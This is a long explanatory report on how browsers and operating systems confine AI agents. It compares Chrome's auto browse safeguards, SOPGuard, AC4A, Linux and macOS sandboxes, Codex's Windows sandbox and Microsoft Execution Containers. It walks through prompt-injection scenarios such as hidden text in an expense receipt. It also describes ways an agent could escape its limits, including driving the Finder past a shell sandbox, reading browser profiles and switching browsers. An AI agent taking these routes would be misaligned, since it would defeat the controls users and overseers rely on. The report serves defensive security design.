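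| Sensitive sites | Asks the user before the agent opens, for example, a banking or medical site | Fixed list |
| Sign-in | Asks the user before Google's password manager logs in; the model has no direct access to stored passwords | Apparently a fixed rule |
| Purchases, payments and messages | Tries to pause so that the user can approve the step or complete it | At least partly a model |
| User Alignment Critic | Vetoes actions that do not fit the task | Model |
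| Page scanner | Looks for prompt injection on every page the agent reads | Model |

The fixed rules are narrow, and a model makes the most important decision, which sites a task needs. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it is unclear how this model judges relevance or how well it withstands malicious input. It does not read web pages, but the planning model that sends it proposals does. A compromised planner could presumably propose an attacker's site whose name sounds relevant.

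Page scanners have done poorly in outside tests. Wang and colleagues tested five published detectors, not including Google's, and all of them missed many poisoned pages or flagged many clean ones. WebSentinel, which caught the most poisoned pages, missed at most 1 per cent of them but flagged between 6 and 44 per cent of clean pages, depending on the site. Parker presents Google's scanner as one layer among several, which seems the right role for it.

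The first version of the design was also simpler than planned. It tracked only the read-writable list, which may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found Gemini reading embedded pages from other origins. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), which restated the design for companies in August, again describes the critic and the limit to relevant sites but doesn't mention a separate read-only list. It also says that Chrome requires human approval before any high-stakes action, whereas Parker wrote only that the agent "will try to pause". Neither account gives an attack success rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much each layer contributes.

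### Tracking the data

Data can still leak between two permitted sites. If a task involves both an email account and a public forum, Chrome's lists allow the agent to read the email and write on the forum. In January 2026, Trail of Bits recommended extending the same-origin policy to agents themselves in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, which does this by tracking the flow of data.

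SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with the origin of the page it came from. When the agent writes a summary or calculates an average, the result inherits the labels of the data used to produce it. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, it stops and prompts the user.

It is hard to determine which data went into a result. Attaching every label from the session would be safe but would cause constant false alarms, so SOPGuard uses the agent's own model to identify the data. GPT-5.4's answers had an average overlap of at least 0.955 out of 1 with those of human annotators. SOPGuard compares labels by a fixed rule, but the labels depend on the agent's model, which prompt injection targets.

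SOPGuard reduced leaks on the researchers' benchmark to zero and increased running time by about 2 to 6 per cent. By their definition, however, a transfer that the user approves does not count as a violation. The result therefore shows that the browser asked for approval, but it does not show how tired users would have answered.

### Taking away the user's logins

A browser can also limit the harm by giving the agent less to misuse. Atlas's Agent Mode has a signed-out setting that keeps the agent from using the user's sessions. The agent can still compare prices or read public pages, but if it is hijacked, it has no account to act on. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had to switch on the logged-in setting before the agent would read personalised pages, and the setting then persisted. A user who needs it for one task may leave it on for the next.

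A separate browser profile partly limits what an agent can reach. It has its own cookies, history and extensions, so the user can log in only to the sites the agent needs. If the profile is logged in only to the finance website, the agent cannot reach the user's email through it, but it can still do anything the user can do on the finance website. The agent's profile and the user's own profile normally belong to the same account on the computer, so the operating system does not stop a program that can read one from reading the other.

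A cloud browser runs on the provider's machine and only displays its pages on the user's screen. The agent gets no files or saved logins from the user's laptop unless the user supplies them. If the user logs in to a site in the cloud browser, the agent can use that session as it could on the laptop, and the provider's machine becomes part of the trusted computing base.

Site lists can exclude the most dangerous accounts. Claude for Chrome blocks some sensitive categories of sites, including banking, while Chrome asks the user before acting on banking sites. Blocking protects better against injection and does not depend on the user's attention, but it also prevents legitimate banking tasks. Companies can set their own lists. Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, a help page for administrators, lists three policies that switch auto browse on or off and specify the sites where it may or may not work.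 The page still describes the feature as unavailable to company-managed users, although Google announced in April 2026 that eligible Workspace customers in the United States could use it.

These arrangements also depend on the browser's extensions. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that malicious extensions could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude's Chrome extension. Claude for Chrome itself had access to all sites when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it, and it could run its own scripts in any page, including inside iframes from other origins.

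### Permissions inside a page

Permissions set by origin are coarse. Separate lists for reading and writing can let an agent view a calendar without changing it, but a write list must allow both adding an appointment and deleting the whole calendar, or neither, because both are changes on the same site. AC4A, which grants permissions over an application's data, can separate the two.

Sharma and Grossman's configuration file for Microsoft's Outlook calendar links the main grid to reading the displayed month, and the "New event" button to creating an appointment. The month changes as the user moves through the calendar, so AC4A extracts it from the page each time. Many sites generate the internal names of page elements at random, so AC4A identifies elements by stable features such as a button's label.

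AC4A covers forbidden page elements with dark boxes marked with a cross, and updates the boxes whenever the page or the permissions change. In a test on the travel site Expedia, permission to read flights revealed the flight search but left a car rental pop-up covered. The agent could choose a flight but could not book it until the user granted permission to create that specific booking. It then needed another permission to read the credit card details.

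The boxes suit an agent that works from screenshots, but they are part of the page's styling, so an agent that can run its own scripts in the page could presumably remove them. AC4A also has no way to state a condition such as "check out only if the total is below 200 dollars". A developer would have to define purchases below that amount as a separate kind of resource.

### The expense claim inside the browser

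The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips* lists submitting expense reports among the intended uses of Google's auto browse. Suppose the employee gives the task to an agent that runs only in the browser. It has no shell, and web pages cannot search the laptop's folders, so the agent can take the neighbouring files only if the product lets it choose files to upload.

If the hidden text in the receipt names the attacker's own website, the origin lists should stop the transfer, as long as the gating model judges the site irrelevant. If it names the attacker's account on a file-sharing service that the task already uses, the origin is on the list, and only the critic or a confirmation can prevent the upload. Chrome's sign-in prompt doesn't appear because the employee is already logged in. A confirmation before the agent submits the claim can help catch a wrong amount,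 but it may come after the files have been uploaded.

### When the agent works from outside the browser

An agent with access to the user's desktop session can move the mouse and type in an ordinary browser window without using the browser's built-in agent. The browser generally cannot distinguish this from the user's own input. Chrome's origin lists and critic are part of auto browse, its built-in agent, so they do not restrict the desktop agent. If a site requests the camera, the desktop agent can click "Allow" itself.

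An agent running under the user's account can normally also read the browser's profile directly from the disk. The profile is a folder that contains cookies and saved passwords. Browsers encrypt the most sensitive parts, but they have to decrypt them while running under the same account, so encryption makes theft harder without ruling it out. An attacker with a stolen session cookie can often use the account it belongs to from another machine without the password.

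An agent can avoid the limits set by one browser by opening a different program. Google's *Set Chrome policies for users or browsers* says that some policies apply only when somebody signs in with a company account. Policies for an enrolled browser apply whenever anyone opens Chrome on that computer, whether or not they sign in. Neither kind covers other browsers. Perplexity's *Comet policies and controls* tells administrators that they can reuse Chrome's policies by changing the application's identifier, so they have to do this for each browser on the machine.

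The browser can still enforce some limits. The same-origin policy still applies to scripts, so a malicious page cannot read the user's other tabs without the agent's help. Company rules that cover all of a browser's users also still apply. Berschadski describes data-loss rules in Chrome's paid version for companies that block transfers of sensitive material by both people and agents. These rules should apply regardless of who is clicking, while the site lists for auto browse restrict only auto browse. A cloud browser keeps its cookies off the laptop, so an agent on the desktop can misuse the open window but cannot copy the profile.

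The website can refuse more if it has a record of what the user asked for. Before the agent started each task, Hossen gave the test site a list of the approvals and addresses that the task authorised. The agents followed the malicious notes as before, but the site rejected the request in all 70 attack runs. The action went through in all 73 runs in which the user had asked for it. In a real deployment, somebody has to send that list to the site. If it comes from the computer that the agent controls, the agent could send a false one.

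## Limits the operating system sets on files, processes and accounts

A program must make a system call to open a file, start another program or connect to the network, and the kernel allows or refuses the request. Shell commands, Python scripts and the agent's own file tool all make these calls, so a limit in the kernel can cover requests that a rule about one named tool misses.

### How the kernel checks an access

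Every running program, or process, carries a record of the account it runs under. On Linux and macOS this is mainly a user number and a list of groups, and on Windows it is an object called an access token. Each file has an owner and a list of who may read, change or run it. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel checks the process's record against the file's. If the account has permission, the process receives a handle, which it uses for later reads and writes. Otherwise it gets an error.

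The kernel generally checks a file's permissions when a process opens the file and does not repeat the check for every read. If the owner withdraws permission while the file is open, the process can normally continue reading, so tightening permissions halfway through a task may come too late. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted reusing the result of an earlier check in this way.

A bigger problem is ambient authority, which arises because the kernel checks which account a program runs under, not which program it is. If an employee keeps receipts in one folder and salary letters in the next, an agent running under the employee's account can read both. Removing the account's permission to read the salary letters would not help for long. A file's owner can change its permissions, so the agent, running as the owner, could restore access with a single command.

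One remedy is for the operating system to restrict particular processes beyond the ordinary account check. The other is to run the agent under its own account.

### Restricting a process on macOS and Linux

macOS includes a sandbox called Seatbelt. A profile lists what a process may do, and the kernel refuses everything else even if the user's account has the right. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex starts each command on a Mac through a tool called `sandbox-exec`, with a profile that matches the mode the user has chosen. In the usual mode for local work, a command can write only in the project folder and temporary folders, and has no network access.

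On Linux, developers combine several mechanisms. One of them, bubblewrap, starts a process in its own namespaces, a kernel feature that can give a group of processes a separate file tree or network. Bubblewrap builds the file tree from selected folders of the real one and can make some of them read-only. A process inside has no path to the folders that bubblewrap left out, so it cannot open them. If its network namespace has no outside connection, it also cannot send data over the network.

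Landlock keeps the normal file tree and adds rules to it. A process gives the kernel a list of folders and the operations it needs in each, and the kernel refuses the rest from then on. The process can add restrictions later but cannot remove any. Landlock requires no administrator rights, so an ordinary program can confine itself before it runs untrusted code. Newer kernels extend Landlock to TCP ports and some communication between processes. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) reports that Landlock does not cover UDP or ICMP, two other protocols that can carry data off the machine.

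Seccomp filters system calls, so it can block a whole type of operation, such as opening a network connection. It is badly suited to rules about particular files because a call to open a file contains only the address in the process's memory where the file's name is stored, and a seccomp filter cannot read what is stored there. A supervising program can look up the name, but another thread of the process might replace it after the check and before the kernel uses it. Developers therefore usually leave file rules to Landlock or bubblewrap.

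*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes a Linux version of Codex that used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access. Codex now uses bubblewrap and seccomp by default. Bubblewrap normally works only if ordinary users can create namespaces, but some Linux distributions restrict this because it exposes more of the kernel to attack. For Ubuntu 24.04, OpenAI's *Sandbox* recommends loading an extra security profile that makes an exception for bubblewrap. If that profile is unavailable, *Sandbox* gives a command that turns off the restriction for the whole machine. This lets bubblewrap confine the agent but removes a protection against every other program.

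### What child processes inherit

When a restricted process starts another process, the new one has the same restrictions. For example, OpenAI says that `git`, package managers and test runners stay inside Codex's sandbox when the agent starts them. A script therefore can't get around these limits the way it can get around a rule in the harness. The kernel blocks the deletion of a protected file whether the agent uses `rm`, Python or a program it has just compiled.

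A process that was already running outside the sandbox does not inherit the sandbox's limits. On many developers' computers, Docker, which runs programs in containers, has a background service with administrator rights. Anyone who can send instructions to this service can have it open almost any file on the machine. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* therefore warns against adding an agent to Docker's user group, just as it warns against giving the agent administrator rights. Programs on the same machine often reach such services through Unix sockets. Codex's optional network proxy blocks these sockets unless the user lists them or turns on a setting, with a name beginning with "dangerously", that allows all of them.

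An agent can also write a file inside the sandbox that someone later runs outside it. Git, for example, can run scripts from a project's `.git` folder whenever the developer saves a new version. Codex makes that folder read-only, along with `.codex` and `.agents`, which can hold an agent's own settings and instructions. This deals with part of the problem Li and colleagues found when coding agents could write to their own settings files. The project's build scripts usually remain writable, because editing them is part of the agent's job. If the developer runs one in an ordinary terminal, it has all the developer's permissions.

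### The parts of Claude Code outside its sandbox

An agent consists of several processes, and its developer has to decide which of them to confine. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes Claude Code's sandbox, which covers shell commands. It works on macOS, Linux and the Linux environment within Windows, and it is off by default. Even when it is on, the agent has other ways to reach files and websites:

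| Route | What limits it |
|---|---|
| A shell command and the processes it starts | The operating system sandbox |
| Claude Code's built-in tools for files and web pages | Permission rules in the harness |
| Local MCP servers, hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) and helper commands | Only the rights of the user's account |
| A shell command on the user's list of exceptions | Permission rules in the harness, without the sandbox |

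If the user forbids sandboxed commands to read a folder of login keys, `cat` can no longer print a key, but Claude Code's built-in Read tool still can unless a separate permission rule stops it. The sandbox's list of allowed websites doesn't apply to the built-in web tool either. Mediation is incomplete because Claude Code doesn't run these tools under the restrictions of Seatbelt or bubblewrap, not because of a flaw in either one. Rules about named tools have the opposite gap, since they cover the tool but not other programs that can read the same files.

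Confining the whole agent would close these gaps, but the harness needs a connection to the model and usually an API key, and commands in the same sandbox could then reach both. OpenAI warns that when developers run all of Codex in a container with its inner sandbox turned off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the Codex login. A second, tighter sandbox around the commands would help but would require more configuration.

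Claude Code's default rules are also much stricter about writing than reading. Sandboxed commands can read most of the machine, including the files where programmers keep server keys and cloud credentials. They also inherit any secrets in Claude Code's environment variables, which are settings that a program passes to the programs it starts. Users can deny access to all of these. Until they do, the main protection is the network limit, which can keep stolen secrets from reaching an attacker. Commands have no direct connection to the internet, and a proxy checks each destination against a list of permitted sites that starts out empty. But once the user permits even one site for ordinary work, commands may be able to send secrets out through it.

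Anthropic has reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in its internal use. This figure measures interruptions, not prevented attacks, and the reduction depends on letting sandboxed commands run without approval. Sandboxing still helps with approval fatigue, because the harness can prompt users only for commands that need access outside the sandbox.

### How much a sandbox slows the agent down

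A coding agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so developers are reluctant to use a sandbox that takes a third of a second to start. Wang and Zheng built Sandlock, a sandbox for Linux, to show that a sandbox can start much faster. It needs no administrator rights and combines Landlock and seccomp with a supervising program outside the sandbox.

Sandlock leaves as many decisions as possible to the kernel. Landlock and seccomp enforce rules that can be written in advance, such as which folders a command may change. The supervisor handles only decisions that depend on what the command does while it runs, such as which server it contacts. To read a new program's arguments safely, the supervisor first freezes every process that could alter them. It refuses any operation it cannot check safely.

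On Wang and Zheng's test computer, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. Docker took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock to start and finish a command that only printed a line of text, so the comparison mainly measures start-up time. Redis, a fast database, handled about as many requests with Sandlock as without it, but only about 76 per cent as many with Docker. The supervisor's checks had a larger effect, lengthening the round trip of a small network message from 20 to 55 microseconds, but this hardly matters to an agent that waits a second or more for a language model.

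The supervisor also lets the limits change during a task. Installing a software package requires network access, but the tests that come next may not. Sandlock can detect when the test program starts and withdraw network access for the rest of the run. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on a program's name to enforce a limit, because hostile code can rename itself. They use the name only as a signal to tighten the kernel's rules.

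Sandlock can also hold back a command's changes to files until someone accepts or discards them. This may suit users better than a prompt for each change, because they can judge the whole result at once. But Sandlock cannot take back a message already sent over the network.

The evidence for Sandlock's security is thinner than the evidence for its speed. The researchers ran ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden file or contact a server that was not on the list. Sandlock gave the intended result each time, but nobody tried to break out in those tests. Sandlock also relies on the kernel, so a kernel flaw could defeat it. Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine instead when hostile users share a machine.

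### Why Windows needed a different design

Codex for Windows had no sandbox when David Wiesen joined its team in September 2025. Users could either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or let Codex run everything without restriction. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes how OpenAI tried to reproduce the limits it had on other systems. OpenAI wanted Codex to be able to read almost anywhere, write in the project folder and use the internet only with permission.

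Windows already has several forms of isolation, and OpenAI considered three:

- **AppContainer** is Windows' own sandbox for applications. It gives strong isolation to an app whose developer knows in advance what the app will need. Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever else a task requires, so nobody could draw up that list.
- **Windows Sandbox** is a temporary virtual machine with a fresh desktop, which disappears when the user closes it. It can run almost any program, but Codex was supposed to work with the user's actual files and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include the feature.
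- **Integrity levels** label processes and files as low, medium or high. A low-level process cannot write to a medium-level file, even if the user's account could. OpenAI could have run Codex at the low level and relabelled the project folder to match. But then any other low-level process on the machine could have written there too, including one that Windows had placed at that level because it was untrustworthy.

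The objection to AppContainer is that it suits a coding agent's work poorly, not that it is weak. A coding agent may need a new build tool in the middle of a task, whereas a word processor or a game has stable needs.

### Two checks on every write

OpenAI's first working version used the access lists that Windows attaches to files. Each list pairs security identifiers with permissions. Most identifiers belong to users or groups, but a program can create one that belongs to nobody. Codex created one called `sandbox-write` and gave it permission to change the project folder.

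Codex then ran commands with a write-restricted token. For an ordinary process, Windows checks only whether the user's account may write to a file. With this token, at least one identity on a separate, restricted list must have permission as well. Codex put three identities on the list, namely `sandbox-write`, the current login session and Everyone, the Windows group that covers all users. Both checks have to succeed:

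| Where the command tries to write | User's account | Restricted list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project folder | Has permission | `sandbox-write` has permission | Allowed |
| The project's `.git` folder | Has permission | Codex has explicitly denied `sandbox-write` | Refused |
| The user's other documents | Has permission | No identity has permission | Refused |
| A temporary folder that anyone may change | Has permission | Everyone has permission | Allowed |

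The last row is a gap because the token cannot protect folders that give write access to Everyone. Vaughan (2026), a developer who writes about Codex, notes that some temporary and older folders on Windows do this.

The extra check applies only to writing, so commands could still read whatever the user could read. OpenAI wanted to allow this access because programming tools read files from all over the machine. Setup could be slow in a large project, and changing the rules meant editing the access lists on real folders. To change the rules on a Mac, Codex only has to generate a different Seatbelt profile.

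### Why blocking the network required separate accounts

The first version could not enforce its network limit because OpenAI wanted to avoid asking for administrator rights, which Windows generally requires for new firewall rules. Codex instead set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address on the same computer. It also made Git's secure connections fail immediately and placed fake versions of two common networking programs where the shell would find them before the real ones.

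This stopped many ordinary tools, but only because they followed the settings. A program could ignore the variables or open a connection directly, and Windows would allow it. Wiesen called the protection "advisory". Malicious code would get around it, and so would a harmless program with its own networking code. OpenAI decided this was too weak and accepted the need for administrator rights.

Even with those rights, it could not write a suitable firewall rule for the existing design. Windows Firewall can select traffic by user account, program or port, but not by an extra identity such as `sandbox-write`. A rule for the user's account would have cut off the user as well. A rule for `codex.exe` would not have covered Git and Python, which run as separate programs, and a rule for `python.exe` would have blocked every Python program on the computer. Blocking a port would not have worked either,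 because OpenAI wanted to stop all outgoing traffic from one group of processes and leave the rest alone.

The solution was to run commands under separate user accounts. With an administrator's approval, a setup program creates two local accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from the offline account, and Codex uses the online account for commands allowed to access the network. Commands under both accounts still run with write-restricted tokens. The Codex harness itself continues to run as the real user, outside the boundary.

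A Windows user normally cannot read another user's personal folder, so commands that had worked before would have failed under the new sandbox accounts. The setup program therefore gives these accounts permission to read the user's profile and the main system and program folders. Wiesen describes the list of folders as a best effort. Granting the permissions can take a long time, so it continues in the background. The accounts separate the agent's write and network access from the user's, but the agent can still read much of what the user can.

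`codex.exe` runs as the real user and could not reliably launch a process with a restricted token for another account. To run a command, it now starts a small program as the sandbox user, and that program creates the restricted token and launches the command. The trusted computing base includes the setup program, this launcher, the access lists, the firewall and the stored passwords of the two accounts, which Codex encrypts and keeps where the sandbox accounts cannot read them.

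OpenAI still offers the version without administrator rights, called "unelevated". Vaughan reports that companies can stop developers from switching to it by requiring the stronger "elevated" version. The elevated version's token still has Everyone on its list, so it presumably still fails to protect folders that anyone may change.

*Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026), which OpenAI published in November 2026, gives a broader account of the sandbox on all three operating systems. It also covers a network proxy that lets a user limit where commands connect, instead of choosing only between no network access and full access. One example runs an MCP server with the `codex sandbox` command. Claude Code leaves MCP servers outside its own sandbox, but a developer can use `codex sandbox` to put one under the same kind of file and network limits as a shell command. Bolin presents the sandbox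 as an addition to training the model well, meant to let Codex work in the user's existing environment.

### Should an agent be its own user?

OpenAI created separate accounts because its firewall rule depended on them. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* argues that every personal agent should have its own account and home folder even without such a rule, because an agent that makes its own decisions should count as another user of the computer. The paper notes that people rarely share all their privileges, even with someone they trust, and that companies do not give a new employee access to everything.

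Under this proposal, the agent starts with access only to its home folder, and the user adds other files when a task requires them. The agent may run only a short list of commands and never has administrator rights. A proxy limits its traffic to a list of permitted destinations, and the system caps its use of the processor, memory and disk so that a runaway agent cannot freeze the machine. Linux already has the mechanisms to enforce all of these limits.

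An agent that runs under a separate account does not own the employee's files, so it cannot restore its own access to them. The account's limits also apply to every process the agent runs, including MCP servers and the harness, provided they all start under that account. The system's records can then show whether the employee or the agent deleted a file.

The objection to giving an agent its own account is that people use these agents because the agents have their access. An agent with a separate account cannot use the employee's documents, saved logins or installed tools unless someone grants it access. These exceptions can grow quickly. Codex's sandbox accounts, for example, needed permission to read most of the places that the user could read. An office worker is unlikely to edit access lists before each task, and one who tires of refusals may share the entire home folder and leave it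 shared.

This is a strong objection to separate accounts for agents that are supposed to continue whatever the user was doing. It is weaker for an agent with a fixed task, such as processing invoices from one folder, because an administrator can set up the account once. Codex's accounts are still useful despite their broad read access, because they let the firewall block the agent's network access without blocking the user's, which no restriction on the user's own account could do.

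### Microsoft Execution Containers

OpenAI had to assemble its Windows sandbox from parts that Microsoft had designed for other purposes. Microsoft now offers a ready-made system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which it introduced as an early preview in June 2026 and made generally available in October.

A developer writes a policy that lists the files and network destinations a task requires. MXC translates the policy into the rules of a particular sandbox and starts the task inside it. Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent may change the website's files and read the production server's configuration, which it needs to understand how the site runs. It may not change the configuration, even if it concludes that doing so is the quickest way to finish. The policy stays outside the agent's control,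 so the agent cannot grant itself more access.

The developer can choose how much of the agent to run in the container, from a single piece of generated code to the harness and everything it starts. If the harness runs inside the container, MXC could cover the file tools and MCP servers that Claude Code's sandbox omits, but the policy would also have to allow everything the harness needs.

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) recommends process isolation for coding agents, because it starts quickly and lets them work in the user's normal environment. The agent's code runs in its own process, and Windows blocks access to files and network destinations that the policy doesn't allow. GitHub's Copilot CLI, another command-line coding agent, already uses process isolation. Varlock's *MXC (Windows)*, a guide for users of a credentials tool, describes the default Windows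 sandbox as similar to AppContainer, the mechanism OpenAI had rejected. MXC makes such a sandbox easier to configure, but somebody still has to know what the agent will need. Wiesen nonetheless said in Microsoft's announcement that OpenAI was working with Microsoft to combine Codex with MXC.

The same policy format works with other kinds of sandbox. dsebastien's *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* lists bubblewrap as the default on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. According to dsebastien's notes on the October release, a policy can also restrict the clipboard and the display. A common format saves developers from learning each system's rules, but it can hide differences in strength between sandboxes. During the preview, MXC could not enforce a list of forbidden folders on Windows. On Linux and macOS, programs could ignore its network proxy, the same weakness that had led OpenAI to redesign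 its Windows sandbox.

In the preview's documentation, Microsoft warned that the sandboxes would change, that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently", and that the default policies allowed too much. General availability means Microsoft now supports the product for ordinary use, but a company that relies on a particular limit should test it on each operating system. Some parts were unfinished at the October release. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that central policies for company computers would follow "soon", and Microsoft used the same word for the feature that distinguishes an agent's activity from its user's. In June, Microsoft had also planned to add small virtual machines for riskier work and separate login sessions for long-running agents.

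### The expense claim at the operating system

Suppose the employee's agent runs its shell commands in a sandbox with Claude Code's default rules. If the agent follows the hidden text in the receipt, a shell command can read the neighbouring folder, because the defaults allow reading almost everywhere. The transfer fails if the address is not on the list of permitted destinations, but it may succeed if the attacker has an account on a permitted service. A rule against reading the neighbouring folder stops the shell command, but the built-in file tool can still open the same files.

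Running the agent under a separate account gives better protection. If that account can read only the receipts, the kernel stops the shell, the file tool and any program they start from opening the neighbouring folder, however persuasive the hidden text is. But the employee is logged in to the finance website in a browser that runs under the employee's account. To file the claim, the agent needs either its own login or control of that browser.

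If an agent can move the mouse in an employee's browser, it can click the upload button and pick a file from a neighbouring folder. The kernel allows this because the request comes from the employee's browser and the file belongs to the employee.

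## Limits on what the agent can see and click

When an agent clicks a button that opens a file, the application that owns the button requests the file from the kernel, using its own rights. Restrictions on the agent's process, such as a sandbox around its shell, therefore don't limit what the agent does through other applications' windows.

A file permission specifies an operation and an object, such as reading one folder, but permission to click specifies neither because a click's effect depends on what is under the pointer. If a file manager, an email program and a logged-in browser are open, an agent that can click anywhere can do most of what the user can do in all three. Permission to see the screen likewise covers whatever is displayed.

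### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy", which Hossen applies to browser agents, comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). In the 1970s Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers, had a compiler that let customers name a file for debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system folder so that it could record usage statistics there. The same folder held the billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

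Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which it was using for a particular write.

An agent with a mouse can make a deputy of almost any application. Suppose that an agent on a Mac runs its shell commands in a sandbox that denies access to a folder called Salaries, but the agent can also see the screen and click:

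1. The agent runs a command to open a letter in Salaries. The kernel checks the command's process, finds the sandbox's rule and refuses.
2. The agent double-clicks Salaries in the Finder, the Mac's file manager. The window system delivers the click to the Finder.
3. The Finder asks the kernel for the folder's contents. It runs as the user and outside the sandbox, so the kernel allows the request.
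4. The agent opens the letter from the Finder window and reads it in a screenshot. It can also drag a copy into its project folder, where its shell commands can read the file normally.

The kernel works as designed when it refuses the agent's command and allows the Finder's request, but it has no record that the Finder was acting on the agent's click.

Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use for each request. Some applications soon needed more than two, and Hardy concluded that the real remedy was capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. If customers had been required to supply a capability for the output file instead of a name, only someone who already had access to the billing records could have directed the compiler's output to them.

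Today's desktops use the file picker to grant permissions. A sandboxed application may have no general access to the user's documents, but when the user chooses one in a system dialog, the application gets access to that document. This is safe only if the user makes the choice. An agent that controls the mouse can choose the file itself, so giving agents general control of input weakens every protection that treats a click as consent.

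### What each desktop checks

macOS has two permissions for this, which the user grants to each application. Screen Recording lets an application capture what is on the screen. Accessibility, which exists for screen readers and other assistive software, lets an application operate other applications' controls and send them clicks and keystrokes. It also gives access to the text and labels in their windows, so an agent that has Accessibility but not Screen Recording can still read much of what is there.

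Neither the Accessibility nor the Screen Recording permission is limited to particular applications. An agent with Accessibility can operate the calculator or the email program, and it keeps this access across tasks until the user withdraws it. Programs the user never considered can also get these permissions, because macOS generally treats a command-line program as part of the terminal application that started it. If a developer once gave the terminal Screen Recording for another tool, any coding agent started from that terminal has it too.

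macOS does have a narrower permission, Automation, which lets one application send scripted commands to one other application. Even so, permission to control the Finder covers everything that the Finder can do by script.

Windows lets ordinary desktop programs capture the screen and send input to most other windows without an equivalent prompt. The main barrier is User Interface Privilege Isolation, which uses the same integrity levels that OpenAI considered for its file sandbox. A program cannot send input to a window whose process has a higher level. But an agent that the user starts normally runs at the medium level, as do the browser, the email program and the file manager, so the barrier doesn't separate them. It mainly stops the agent from operating programs that run with administrator rights. By default, Windows also displays its request for those rights on a separate, secure desktop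 where ordinary programs cannot click.

The barrier blocks input but not screenshots, which can still include an administrator's window. Running the agent at the low level would stop it from clicking in any ordinary window, but then it could hardly do its job.

On Linux, what an agent can see and click depends on the display system. Under the older one, X11, any program connected to the display can normally read the whole screen and send input to every window. Its successor, Wayland, gives ordinary programs no general way to do either, so they have to ask through a portal, a desktop service that shows the user a dialog. The user can usually limit screen capture to a single window or monitor, but permission to use the keyboard, pointer or touchscreen typically isn't limited to one window. Wayland's screen capture permission can therefore be much narrower than Apple's, while its input permission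 is about as broad. An agent with root rights can send input without the portal by creating a virtual keyboard through the kernel.

### Per-app approval in Codex

OpenAI adds a finer limit of its own. OpenAI's *Computer Use* explains that the Codex app on a Mac first needs both Screen Recording and Accessibility. During a task, it then asks the user before it uses each application, and it can see and act only in the ones the user has allowed. The user can choose "Always allow" for an application and take it off the list later. The shell sandbox is separate from both:

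| Limit | What it decides | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| macOS permissions | Whether Codex can capture the screen and operate other applications at all | macOS |
| App approval | Which applications Codex may see and operate | Apparently Codex itself |
| Shell sandbox | Which files and network addresses Codex's commands can reach | The kernel, with rules that Codex supplies |

Only app approval distinguishes the calculator from the email program. macOS cannot limit Accessibility to one app, so Codex presumably has to enforce app approval in its own code. App approval can therefore stop a model that has followed a malicious instruction, but an attacker who took over the Codex process could probably click anywhere.

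The shell sandbox doesn't restrict what an approved application does, so approving the Finder largely undoes any rule that keeps the shell out of a folder. OpenAI warns that computer use can change things outside the project folder. Even changes to the project may not show up for review until the application has saved them to disk.

OpenAI does not let Codex operate terminal applications or its own window, since Codex could use them to bypass its security rules. In a terminal, for example, it could type a command that the sandbox had refused. Many code editors also contain a terminal, but OpenAI's documentation mentions only terminal apps. Codex also cannot log in as an administrator or approve the computer's security and privacy prompts.

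The access an approval grants depends on the application. Approving a browser gives the agent access to every site where the user is logged in, while approving a calculator gives it access only to the calculator. Codex may ask again before a sensitive or disruptive action, but this helps only if it recognises the action as sensitive or disruptive. If an application has a dedicated plugin or MCP server, OpenAI recommends using that instead of the screen to access data.

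Codex can also work while the Mac is locked, if the user turns this on and starts the task from another device. An Apple authorisation plug-in helps unlock the Mac, which Codex permits only briefly and only for an active task. While the Mac is unlocked, Codex covers every display, and it locks the Mac again if it detects local keyboard or pointer use. These measures keep a passer-by out of the user's session, but they don't limit what the agent can do there, and nobody at the desk can watch it.

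The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use* (2026) reports that the feature reached Windows in May 2026. Codex can work in the background on a Mac while the user does something else, but on Windows it takes over the pointer on the active desktop, so the user cannot keep working in the same session.

### A separate desktop for the agent

Windows can keep several people logged in at once by giving each a session with its own desktop. Session isolation gives the agent its own session too, which Microsoft says separates it from the user's desktop, clipboard, input devices and active sessions. The agent also has its own account.

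The separate desktop keeps the agent from clicking in the user's windows or capturing them. The separate account addresses the confused deputy problem, at least for ordinary applications, by giving the ones the agent opens no more rights than the agent has. A file manager opened in the agent's session runs under the agent's account, so when the agent double-clicks Salaries, the kernel refuses the request, just as it refused the shell command. Background services with higher privileges can still act as deputies, and both sessions depend on the same kernel.

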